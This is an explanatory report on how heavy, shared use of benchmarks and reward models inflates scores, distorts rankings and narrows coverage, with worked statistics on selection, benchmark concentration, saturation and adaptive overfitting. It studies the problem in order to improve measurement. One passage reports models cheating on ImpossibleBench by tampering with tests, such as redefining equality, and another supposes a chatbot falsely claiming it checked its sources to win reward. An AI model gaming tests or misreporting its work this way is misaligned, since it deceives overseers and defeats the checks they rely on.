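# Whether heavy reuse of a few benchmarks and reward models distorts what AI training and evaluation measure

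## What it means for a measure to be distorted by use

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers and researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be answering exam questions, fixing bugs in real software or solving visual puzzles, and the scoring rule may be a list of correct answers or a program that checks the result. The tasks that count towards the score are called the test set, and developers should not train a system on them. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores.

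A benchmark score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the target, which is what people usually want instead of the score itself. For a company choosing a coding model, the target is skill at real software work.

Developers also use proxies in training. To improve a chatbot's answers, they collect pairs of answers, ask people or another AI which answer in each pair is better, and train a reward model on those choices. The reward model can then score any new answer, and the developers train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. A simpler method is to sample, say, a hundred answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score, without training the chatbot further. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes the reward model as an imperfect proxy for what users prefer, since it learns from limited data.

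AI developers rely on a few well-known benchmarks, and many reward models share the same data. Anyone who has to use a score therefore needs to know how far heavy, shared use has made these benchmarks and reward models diverge from what they are meant to measure.

### What can go wrong with a score

Score inflation means a system scores higher on the benchmark than it would on fresh tasks of the same kind. Rank distortion means the benchmark ranks systems in a different order than fresh tasks would. Coverage narrowing means developers shift effort from what the benchmark leaves out to what it measures, which can happen even when every score is accurate.

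Each can occur without the others. The example below uses invented numbers for two coding systems, A and B, and a benchmark of bug-fixing tasks that does not cover writing documentation.

| Case | A: benchmark / fresh tasks | B: benchmark / fresh tasks | Documentation, both systems, last year → this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score inflation only | 70 / 60 | 65 / 55 | 50 → 50 |
| Rank distortion only | 60 / 60 | 58 / 63 | 50 → 50 |
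| Coverage narrowing only | 60 / 60 | 55 / 55 | 50 → 40 |

With inflation alone, both systems score ten points higher than they would on fresh tasks, so a buyer who only wants the better one still picks correctly. In the rank-distortion case, B loses points because some of its correct answers break a formatting rule in the benchmark's grader, so the buyer picks the wrong system even though no score is too high. In the last case, scores on a new set of bug-fixing tasks would match the original ones, and the decline in documentation would go unnoticed unless somebody measured it.

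Which distortion matters depends on the decision. A regulator checking whether a system has passed some threshold of ability should worry about inflated scores, while someone choosing between two products can mostly ignore inflation if it raises both scores equally.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The general worry comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the quantity of money in order to control inflation. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, reviewed the system that Britain adopted in 1971 and found it troublesome to run. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalled that countries tended to choose the definition of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances could explain some of that, but the breakdowns seemed worst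 for the definitions that the banks had chosen to target.

At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view independently, and *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) credits him with reaching it first. Campbell argued that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. This goes further than Goodhart's remark because it describes damage to the activity as well as to the measurement. Coverage narrowing is damage of this sort.

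Most people know the idea from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the thing people aim at, which this report calls the proxy.) This is a stronger claim than Goodhart's because it drops his "tend to". Taken literally, it implies that every popular benchmark is a bad measure, even one whose scores are uniformly inflated but still rank systems correctly. Judging a particular score requires knowing how the measure fails and by how much.

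### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* and splits the law into four mechanisms, which often occur together.

The regressional mechanism is the mildest. Selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for the target and partly for the error in the proxy. A developer who tests many versions of a model and keeps the top scorer will tend to keep one that was lucky in which questions the test included. Likewise, the answer with the highest reward out of a hundred ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrates it. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with any inexact measure.

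Extremal failures occur when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between proxy and target no longer holds. Garrabrant gives the example of basketball, where height goes with ability among ordinary people, but the tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 50. Up to 95%, a better system can gain points by being right more often. A system that scores 98% must have matched the key on at least 30 of the faulty questions, and so answered them incorrectly. With a reward model, this failure begins when training pushes the chatbot towards answers unlike any that the annotators compared, because the model's scores for those answers are extrapolations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also contrasts interpolation with extrapolation, and adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate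 because the relationship can change sharply.

The causal mechanism requires someone to intervene. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher whose pupils take two tests with correlated scores. If the teacher drills general test-taking skills, this changes one of the reasons the scores were correlated, and the correlation is likely to fall. Similarly, if a developer drills a model on a benchmark's multiple-choice format, the score can rise without the model learning more about the subject. Garrabrant said in his post that he had no good AI example, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gave one for reward models. If informative answers are both longer and better, the reward model may learn length as a sign of quality, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper notes that this would look much like the regressional case in its experiments,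 so a curve of reward against quality cannot distinguish the two by itself.

Adversarial failures involve an agent with goals of its own. A vendor may train on the test questions to place higher on a leaderboard, and the model itself can also defeat the scoring. The blog post *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict each other, for instance by requiring the same function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. A program can pass only by tampering, such as redefining the equality operator so that every comparison returns true. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases, the highest rate among the models in the study. This shows that a 2025 model could find ways to cheat, but it doesn't estimate how often models cheat on ordinary benchmarks, because these tasks can't be passed honestly.

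With a reward model, the adversarial case would be a chatbot that works out what the reward model scores highly and writes to match, for example by falsely claiming to have checked its sources. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated such behaviour as unlikely in the models of 2022, and warned that its results might not hold once models became capable of it. "Adversarial" may not be the right word for a model that merely stumbled on a trick during training. The blog post argues that a machine learning system does not distinguish cheating from solving the problem, and does whichever works better.

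The four mechanisms apply differently to choosing between finished systems with a proxy and to training a system on one. Choosing does not change the systems, and Garrabrant points out that causal failures cannot arise from such a choice alone. These failures arise when developers change their systems in response to the benchmark. Training against a reward model changes the system throughout, so all four mechanisms can operate there.

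### The regressional case in numbers

The regressional gap can be calculated exactly in a simple model. Each candidate has a true value V and a measurement error E, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is their sum, M = V + E.

A candidate's proxy score is the sum of its true value V and an error E. V and E have the same distribution, so if the score is 2, each has an expected value of 1, and the candidate's true value is on average half its score.

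Now let a developer test 100 candidates and keep the top one. The variance of M is 2, so its standard deviation is √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 averages about 2.51. Multiplying the two gives an expected proxy of about 3.5 for the winner, and half of that, about 1.8, is its expected true value. The rest is error. The same steps give the other rows:

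| Candidates tested | Expected proxy of the winner | Expected true value of the winner | True value if one could choose by V directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The gap in this example comes entirely from picking the candidate with the highest score. No test questions leaked, no developer trained on the format, and each candidate's error averages zero. If the developer ran the winner on a new test with independent error, its expected score would fall from 3.5 to 1.8, so a lower score on new tasks is not in itself evidence that questions leaked.

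Selecting by proxy still helps, since the true value rises down the table. According to Garrabrant's post, the option with the largest proxy is still the best pick, but it is a mistake to believe its score. The post suggests using one proxy to choose and another, with independent error, to estimate how good the choice is. *Embedded Agency* mentions a different remedy, a Bayesian correction, which in this model means halving the score. This requires knowing how large the error is relative to the real differences between candidates. A longer test also helps. If the error comes only from which questions happened to be on the test, using four times as many questions cuts the error's variance to a quarter, and the top scorer among 100 candidates then has an expected proxy of 2.8 and an expected true value of 2.2.

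When some developers choose from more candidates than others, selection can distort rankings as well as inflate scores. Suppose one developer submits the highest-scoring of 100 candidates and a rival submits a single model with a true value of 2.5. On average, the first developer's model scores 3.5 but has a true value of only 1.8, while the rival's better model scores 2.5.

The strength of Goodhart's law depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and finds only a very weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normal. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, then among the top values of the proxy, a higher proxy goes with a lower true value. A percentage score on a benchmark has a ceiling, which limits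 how large an error can be. The output of a reward model often has none, so the assumption of normal errors matters more there. Aouad and colleagues offer some reassurance. They trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger one, which stood in for human judgment, and found that optimising against the small models behaved much like choosing among independent normal draws using noisy information. But their "true" preferences also came from a model, and people's preferences may be less regular.

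Some readers of Garrabrant's post doubt that Goodhart's law covers any of this. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* leans towards keeping the term for things that go wrong unexpectedly, and treats the regressional gap as irreducible error that the law is not about. That seems historically fair, because Goodhart was describing relationships that collapsed when used for control. The gap still matters for reading a leaderboard, because it is the part of any score inflation that would exist even if everyone behaved well, and one has to subtract it before blaming anything else.

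### Heavy use and common use

So far the example has involved one developer optimizing against one measure. Many developers relying on the same measure is a separate issue, and either can occur without the other. A company might test its model on a private test set ten thousand times, adjusting the model after each test. Its scores would drift upwards, but nobody else's would. Alternatively, every developer might run one new benchmark once, publish the result and change nothing. Those scores would be accurate, but everyone's picture of AI ability would rest on one set of tasks.

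Suppose ten developers each test 100 candidates. Each winner has an expected proxy score of 3.5 and an expected true value of 1.8, whether the developers use separate benchmarks or share one. In this model, sharing a benchmark does not inflate anyone's score, and it has the benefit of making the ten scores directly comparable.

Sharing a single benchmark makes inflated scores harder to detect. If ten developers each use a different benchmark, the top model on any one can be tested on the other nine, and the inflation will show if the benchmarks' errors are independent. If all ten use the same benchmark, no such check exists until somebody builds another. Flaws in the shared benchmark, such as a faulty answer key or a grader that gives extra credit for length, also push all ten developers in the same direction, so averaging over developers does not cancel them. Ten developers with different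 blind spots will probably cover most of the work between them, but ten who optimise for the same tasks may all neglect something the benchmark leaves out, such as documentation.

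## Measuring how concentrated the use of benchmarks is

Benchmark use can be concentrated in two ways. Developers may focus mostly on a few of the many benchmarks available, or they may use many benchmarks that all overrate or underrate the same systems, so that a tenth adds little information to the first nine. An effective number expresses either kind of concentration as a count. For the first kind, it is the number of equally used benchmarks that would be just as concentrated, and for the second, the number of fully independent benchmarks that would provide as much information.

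### Counting use

Counting use requires a unit, such as one mention of a benchmark in one model announcement. A benchmark's share is its fraction of all the mentions, and

effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares).

The formula gives n if n benchmarks have equal shares, and 1 if a single benchmark has all the mentions. Suppose a field uses seven benchmarks with shares of 40, 30, 10, 5, 5, 5 and 5 percent. The squared shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.01 and four times 0.0025, which add up to 0.27. Dividing 1 by 0.27 gives 3.7, so use is about as concentrated as it would be with 3.7 equally used benchmarks.

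Rarely used benchmarks hardly change the effective number. If fifty more benchmarks appeared and together received 5% of the mentions, the total would rise from 7 to 57, but the effective number would rise only from 3.7 to 4.1.

The choice of unit matters more. If each release counts once, a company that publishes thirty models a year has thirty times the weight of a company that publishes one. Counting each company once removes that problem, but a benchmark the company mentioned in passing then counts as much as one it reports every time.

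### Counting shared error

Now suppose that n benchmarks measure the same target, that their errors have the same variance, and that the errors of any two have correlation r. If someone averages the n scores, the error of the average has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single benchmark. With m independent benchmarks, the factor would be 1/m. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

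Ten benchmarks with an error correlation of 0.8 are therefore equivalent to 10/8.2, or about 1.2, independent benchmarks. The table shows how little extra benchmarks help when their errors are correlated.

| Benchmarks | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

However many benchmarks one adds, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r.

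Both formulas are special cases of 1/(r + (1 − r)S), which gives the effective number of benchmarks when people weight each one by how often they see it. Here r is the correlation between the benchmarks' errors, and S is the sum of the squared shares. For the seven benchmarks above, S is 0.27, so the effective number is still 3.7 if the errors are independent, but it falls to 1.6 if their correlation is 0.5.

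### Correlated scores are not correlated errors

The r in these formulas is the correlation between errors. The correlation between scores, which anyone can calculate from a leaderboard, is not a reliable substitute because the two can be very different. Scores also correlate because systems differ in ability, and a better system tends to do better on every test.

In the earlier model, a score is the sum of a true value and an error, each with variance 1, so scores on two benchmarks with independent errors correlate at 0.5. If the comparison also includes much weaker and much stronger systems, so that the variance of the true values rises to 9, the scores correlate at 0.9 even though the errors are still independent. Using 0.9 in the formula for ten such benchmarks would therefore make them look equivalent to only 1.1 independent benchmarks, when they are equivalent to ten.

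Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. But Epoch warns that these correlations depend heavily on the range of models compared. One of its measures, the length of task that a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Another, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, whose order can vary more between tests. A fairer check would compare each pair of benchmarks using only models released within the same few months, though that leaves few models to compare.

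Estimating the error correlation r itself requires a separate measure of the target for the same systems, such as their performance on fresh tasks. Researchers can then subtract the score this measure predicts from each benchmark score and correlate the remainders. This method is expensive, and it can overstate r because any error in the separate measure enters both sets of remainders and makes them look related.

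### Dataset use before 2023

The older studies count research papers. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined which datasets machine learning researchers used between 2015 and 2020, across 43,140 papers according to Koch's 2023 summary. Within communities working on a given task, use became concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets. Many communities also borrowed datasets built for other tasks. Across the field, the datasets that dominated use came from researchers at a few elite institutions. This is a separate kind of concentration, because two datasets from one laboratory may share assumptions about what to test and how to label the answers.

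Koch and colleagues tracked concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all datasets get equal use and approaches 1 when one dataset gets nearly all of it. The seven shares in the example above have a Gini coefficient of 0.46. The coefficient measures inequality but doesn't reflect the number of datasets, so a field that split its use equally between two datasets would score 0. The effective number would be 2, which is more informative for someone worried about relying on too few tests.

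Other counts from the period also show that use was very uneven. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that the top 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90%, as did the top 5% of computer vision datasets compared with the other 95%. *DataFinder* (2023) reports that in every field it examined, more than half of the papers using a public dataset used at least one of that field's five most popular.

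### What developers reported in 2025

Company announcements have since become the main place where developers compare models. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark named in the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 large developers in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release.

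The most common benchmarks were AIME 2025 (problems from an American school mathematics contest), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Even AIME 2025, the most common of all, appeared in only 46.8% of the releases analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. The rankings also differ by type of developer and model. GPQA Diamond ranked first among Western companies and eighth among Chinese ones, while LiveCodeBench ranked first for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and fourteenth for closed ones.

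In these figures, reporting is scattered around a small common core of benchmarks rather than confined to the same handful of tests. The published frequencies also give a lower bound on the effective number of benchmarks. AIME 2025 had at most 65 mentions (46.8% of 139), and the lowest counts consistent with the other benchmarks' frequencies bring the total to at least about 1,070. The largest share was therefore at most about 6%. The sum of squared shares cannot exceed the largest share, so its reciprocal, the effective number, was at least 16.

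Sixteen is much higher than the 3.7 in the invented example, but it is based on every mention, including mentions of benchmarks that only one company used, which don't help compare companies. About 85 of the 231 benchmarks appeared in the announcements of two or more developers, and about 55 in those of three or more. A buyer comparing two particular models may find only a few benchmarks reported for both, probably from the core. Scattered reporting also gives developers more room to choose favourable results, which needs a separate check.

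Several of the fifteen most popular benchmarks share a subject or a source, so the group is narrower than it looks. Four of them (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and MATH) test competition mathematics. Another three come from one source. MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam, MMMLU is a translation of its test questions, and MMLU-Pro is a harder extension of it. Researchers have found a substantial number of errors in MMLU, including wrong answers in the key. A translation inherits those errors unless someone corrects them, so errors in MMLU and MMMLU are probably highly correlated, whatever language the model is tested in. Counting the two as separate benchmarks overstates the evidence they provide.

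Developers seem to keep using benchmarks even after errors in them are reported. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, another benchmark in the core, had answers that conflicted with published research. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of the exam's mentions in 2025 came after that report.

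There is also some evidence that the benchmarks cover a narrow range. For example, none of the 231 tested whether a model resists prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text the model reads. But companies usually report such tests in separate safety documents, which the study left out. The announcements show which results companies advertise, so a gap in them isn't enough to show that companies neglect a test. The whole count is limited in the same way, because announcements include only some of a company's tests and don't show how often the company ran each one.

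The study also covers a single year, so it cannot show whether concentration is rising or falling. One count of research papers suggests that the supply of benchmarks and the use of the most popular ones have grown together. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) found that papers about datasets and benchmarks rose from 10.07% of the total in 2022 to 18.16% in 2025, though the 2025 data are partial. It also found that the number of papers using MATH, MMLU and GSM8K has risen sharply since 2023.

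### How many different things the scores measure

Even if developers spread their attention evenly over many benchmarks, the scores might carry much the same information. Factor analysis tests for this, using a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A common version, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. It then finds a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. If a few of these sums account for nearly all the variation, the benchmarks are largely redundant.

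In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 models on standard benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and other abilities. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third was mostly programming. Within a family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute.

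Those models had been through basic training only and are weak by today's standards. Later work on newer models finds a similar pattern, though the size of the first component varies. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used benchmarks created since 2023 and found that the first component captured about half of the variance. A second component, of borderline statistical significance, was associated with high scores on tasks that involve operating a computer or acting over many steps, and with low scores on vision and advanced mathematics. The models that ranked highest on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

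Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) compiled the largest of these tables in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*. It covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with public scores filling 23.3% of the cells. They hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them from the rest, varying the number of components. Two components gave the most accurate predictions. From a model's scores on five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), they could predict its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points.

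They also looked at the parts of the table with no gaps, where two components always explained more than 90% of the variance. This is weaker evidence than the predictions of hidden scores, because the complete parts are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, and the scores of six models can vary in at most five independent directions, whatever the benchmarks measure.

An error of about four points is small enough to place a model roughly, but leading models often differ by less than that. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order, but this figure ignores mistakes between models whose true scores were within five points of each other. Two numbers can therefore summarise most scorecards even if benchmarks really disagree about which of the top models is best.

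How worrying this pattern is depends on why the scores move together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In the "deep" view, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" view, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way. Epoch takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent view, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

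If one ability drives scores on all benchmarks, five benchmarks can stand in for a hundred, and even for tasks that nobody has tested yet. If developers instead improve each ability separately, the five predict performance only on tasks that developers are also working on, and could badly mispredict it on a neglected task. A factor analysis of existing benchmarks could not detect this narrowing of coverage, because it would include no scores for that task.

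Factor analysis can't separate ability from distortion either. Anything that raises a model's scores on every benchmark will end up in the first component, whether it is greater ability or training on material made to resemble the benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite research that links their second component to how much a model had trained on the kind of task being tested, so some of the structure in the table may come from that training. They also caution that a predictable score does not make a benchmark unnecessary. Running it can reveal where a model fails or whether the model has seen the questions before. If a model had memorised one benchmark, there would be a large gap between its predicted and actual scores, which only running the benchmark would reveal.

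### When a benchmark stops separating the best models

When many developers work on the same tests, the leading models may end up with similar scores. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest performance seen on it. The order of the top models on a saturated benchmark is mostly due to chance, so it is a poor basis for choosing between them.

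Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap. For a score s (as a fraction) on a test with n questions, they take the standard error to be √(s(1 − s)/√n). They combine the standard errors of the two scores by adding their squares and taking the square root. R is the gap divided by this combined error, and the index is exp(−R²). It equals 1 when the scores are tied and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

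The usual formula for a standard error divides by n inside the square root, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n to stop very large test sets from dominating the results. Suppose a benchmark has 900 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%. Their formula gives a combined error of 7.7 points, an R of 0.52 and an index of 0.77, which falls in their high saturation class (0.7 to 0.9). With the usual formula, the combined error would be 1.4 points, R would be 2.8 and the index would be 0.0003, in the lowest of their five classes.

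A study of 60 text-based benchmarks found that 29, nearly half, had high or very high saturation. That count depends on the chosen formula, and using the usual standard error would give a lower one. When the researchers switched to the usual standard error as a check, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, though most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The ranking from least to most saturated barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92, so comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable than the count of saturated ones.

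When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the design features together, a benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. On its own, the effect of age was modest and not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. The effect of the number of questions comes partly from how the index is calculated, because a longer test has a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same two scores. Longer tests do separate similar models better, but that follows from sampling and doesn't show that they resist distortion.

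Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a similar age. Multilingual benchmarks also appeared less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Using free-form answers instead of multiple choice made no clear difference, and neither did keeping the test questions private. The result on private questions is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. It also covers only how close the top models' scores were. Keeping questions private could still prevent leaks from inflating scores, even if the best models score about the same.

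The study's most direct evidence on heavy use is that popularity did not predict saturation after accounting for age. The correlation between saturation and the number of developer reports that used a benchmark was only 0.05. However, benchmarks drawn from developer reports entered the sample only if they appeared in at least five reports. This excluded most rarely used benchmarks, so the study largely compares popular benchmarks with very popular ones.

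## Estimating the error from using one test set many times

Heavy use can distort a benchmark even if the test questions stay secret. Developers learn a little about the test set from every score, and when they use scores to decide what to build next, their models come to fit its particular questions. The resulting error depends on how many models they test, how similar those models are and how much feedback they get on each one.

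### The best of many models

Suppose a test has 500 questions, and a model would answer 80% of all questions of that kind correctly. Its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points, because some sets of 500 questions suit the model better than others. If a developer tests only this model, its score is about as likely to be too low as too high.

If the developer tests 100 models, all with a true accuracy of 80%, and reports the highest score, that score will be too high by an average of 2.51 standard errors, or about 4.5 points, if the scores are independent. The calculation is the same as for the 100 candidates earlier.

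Models from one developer usually have trouble with the same questions, so their scores are correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, 80% of the variance in scores is luck that all 100 models share. Shared luck averages zero and does not help any one model win, so only the other 20% inflates the winner's score. The standard deviation of that part is √0.2 × 1.8 = 0.8 points, which makes the winner's score about 2 points too high. The table gives the average inflation in points for other cases.

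| Models tested | 500 questions, independent scores | 500 questions, correlation 0.8 | 5,000 questions, independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

Increasing the number of models from 100 to 1,000 adds only 1.3 points of inflation in the first column, while making the test ten times as long removes more than two thirds of the inflation.

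These figures are for equally good models, whose scores differ only by luck. If the true accuracies of 100 models with independent errors had a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner would usually be one of the better models, and its score would be only about 1.8 points too high.

### When each model depends on earlier scores

So far we have assumed that the developer fixes all the models before seeing any scores. In practice, developers look at a score, change something and test again. The usual formula for a standard error assumes that the model and the test questions are independent, which is no longer true once a score has influenced the model.

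Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that exploits this. Imagine a competition with 500 yes/no questions. The organiser keeps the answers secret but returns a score for every list of guesses. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject can proceed as follows:

1. Submit many lists of random guesses.
2. Keep the lists that score 50% or more.
3. For each question, take a majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

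On average, a kept list is right on about 51.8% of the questions, so each of its answers is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined list scores about 60% after 100 random lists and about 71% after 500. On new questions, the attacker would still score 50%.

Picking the best random list would have raised the score much less, to about 56% after 100 attempts and 57% after 500. Inflation from picking grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of attempts, which is much slower than the square-root growth from combining lists.

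Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a competition with 12,000 hidden answers, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attack strongly inflated the public score, while accuracy on the other 8,000 answers stayed at chance. They used the scoring rules of Kaggle, a machine learning competition website, which at the time rounded scores to five decimal places. Rounding protects against the attack only if it is coarser than about 1/√n for n public answers, or about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000.

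### How large a test set the worst case requires

Adaptive data analysis is the study of this problem. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) asked how many test questions an organiser needs in order to answer m requests for an average, such as a model's accuracy, with every answer within a fixed margin of the truth. The table leaves out constants and, in the last row, logarithmic factors.

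| Requests and answers | Questions needed grow with | Going from 100 to 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| All requests fixed in advance, exact answers | log m | 2 times as many |
| Requests depend on earlier answers, exact answers | m | 100 times as many |
| Requests depend on earlier answers, noisy answers | √m | 10 times as many |

If the organiser gives exact answers, reusing a test is, in the worst case, no better than writing a new one for every request. The organiser can do better by adding a little random noise to each answer, as in differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data. With the right noise, changing any one question would barely change the probability of any given answer, so someone who sees only these answers cannot do much to fit a model to particular questions.

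Dwork and colleagues also give a method that only requires the test set to grow with a power of log m. However, it needs a larger test set when each example has more features, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of features. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite a proof by Steinke and Ullman that, without some limit on the kind of data, every method requires the test set to grow at least as fast as √m in the worst case.

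These growth rates allow for the most damaging possible sequence of requests, such as a deliberate attack. They do not estimate how inflated any actual score is.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt pointed out that a leaderboard doesn't have to give an accurate score for every submission. It only has to show the best score so far. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works like this:

1. Choose a margin, say 1 percentage point, and keep a record of the best score shown so far.
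2. Score each new submission in secret.
3. If the new score beats the record by more than the margin, round it to the nearest multiple of the margin and show it as the new record.
4. Otherwise, show the old record again.

If the record is 80%, a submission that scores 80.6% does not change it, and the participant learns only that the improvement was too small. A submission that scores 81.4% raises the record to 81%.

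With a 1-point margin, the record can rise only about 100 times, however many models the participant submits. When the record doesn't rise, the participant sees a number they already knew. This limits how many different ways the competition can unfold. Blum and Hardt could therefore list every model that might be submitted in any of them and treat the list as fixed in advance, which makes the ordinary statistics valid again.

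"The Ladder: A Reliable Leaderboard for Machine Learning Competitions" proves that for k submissions and n questions, the error in the best score the Ladder displays is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and that no method can guarantee an error below the order of (log k/n)^(1/2). Both bounds depend on k only through its logarithm, so the Ladder prevents the most dangerous effect of adaptive reuse, which is rapid growth in error as submissions accumulate.

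The guarantee is weak. To be 95% confident that the record is within 10 points of the truth after 100 submissions, an organiser would need about 34,000 questions under Blum and Hardt's formula, even with the best choice of margin. The Ladder did far better than the guarantee in their simulated attack, where the inflation was no larger than expected from picking the best random list. That test used a version that sets its margin automatically at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the record holder.

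They also reran a real Kaggle competition with this version of the Ladder, using 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The ranking hardly changed, and the few differences in the top ten were not statistically significant. Because there had been little overfitting in that competition, the result shows that the Ladder does little harm but doesn't show that it was needed.

If each participant has a separate Ladder, the guarantee assumes one account per participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

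Few benchmarks run the Ladder, but researchers may be doing something similar without meaning to. Blum and Hardt suggest that anyone who uses a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is effectively simulating the Ladder. If researchers do use test sets this way, they should overfit much less than the worst case allows.

### What fresh tests showed

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by building new versions of two image benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for almost ten years: CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000. They drew new images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling process.

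Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and new scores followed the old ones along a straight line. For ImageNet the line was

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

A model that scores 70% on the old test would therefore score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scores 80% would score about 68.6%. The better model's lead would grow from 10 points to 11.1. On CIFAR-10, each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.69 additional points on the new one.

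The later, more accurate models tended to lose the least accuracy on new images. Overfitting should have made them lose the most, because they came out of more years of tuning on the same test. Sampling error cannot explain the drop either, since it was at most about 1 point on the new ImageNet test.

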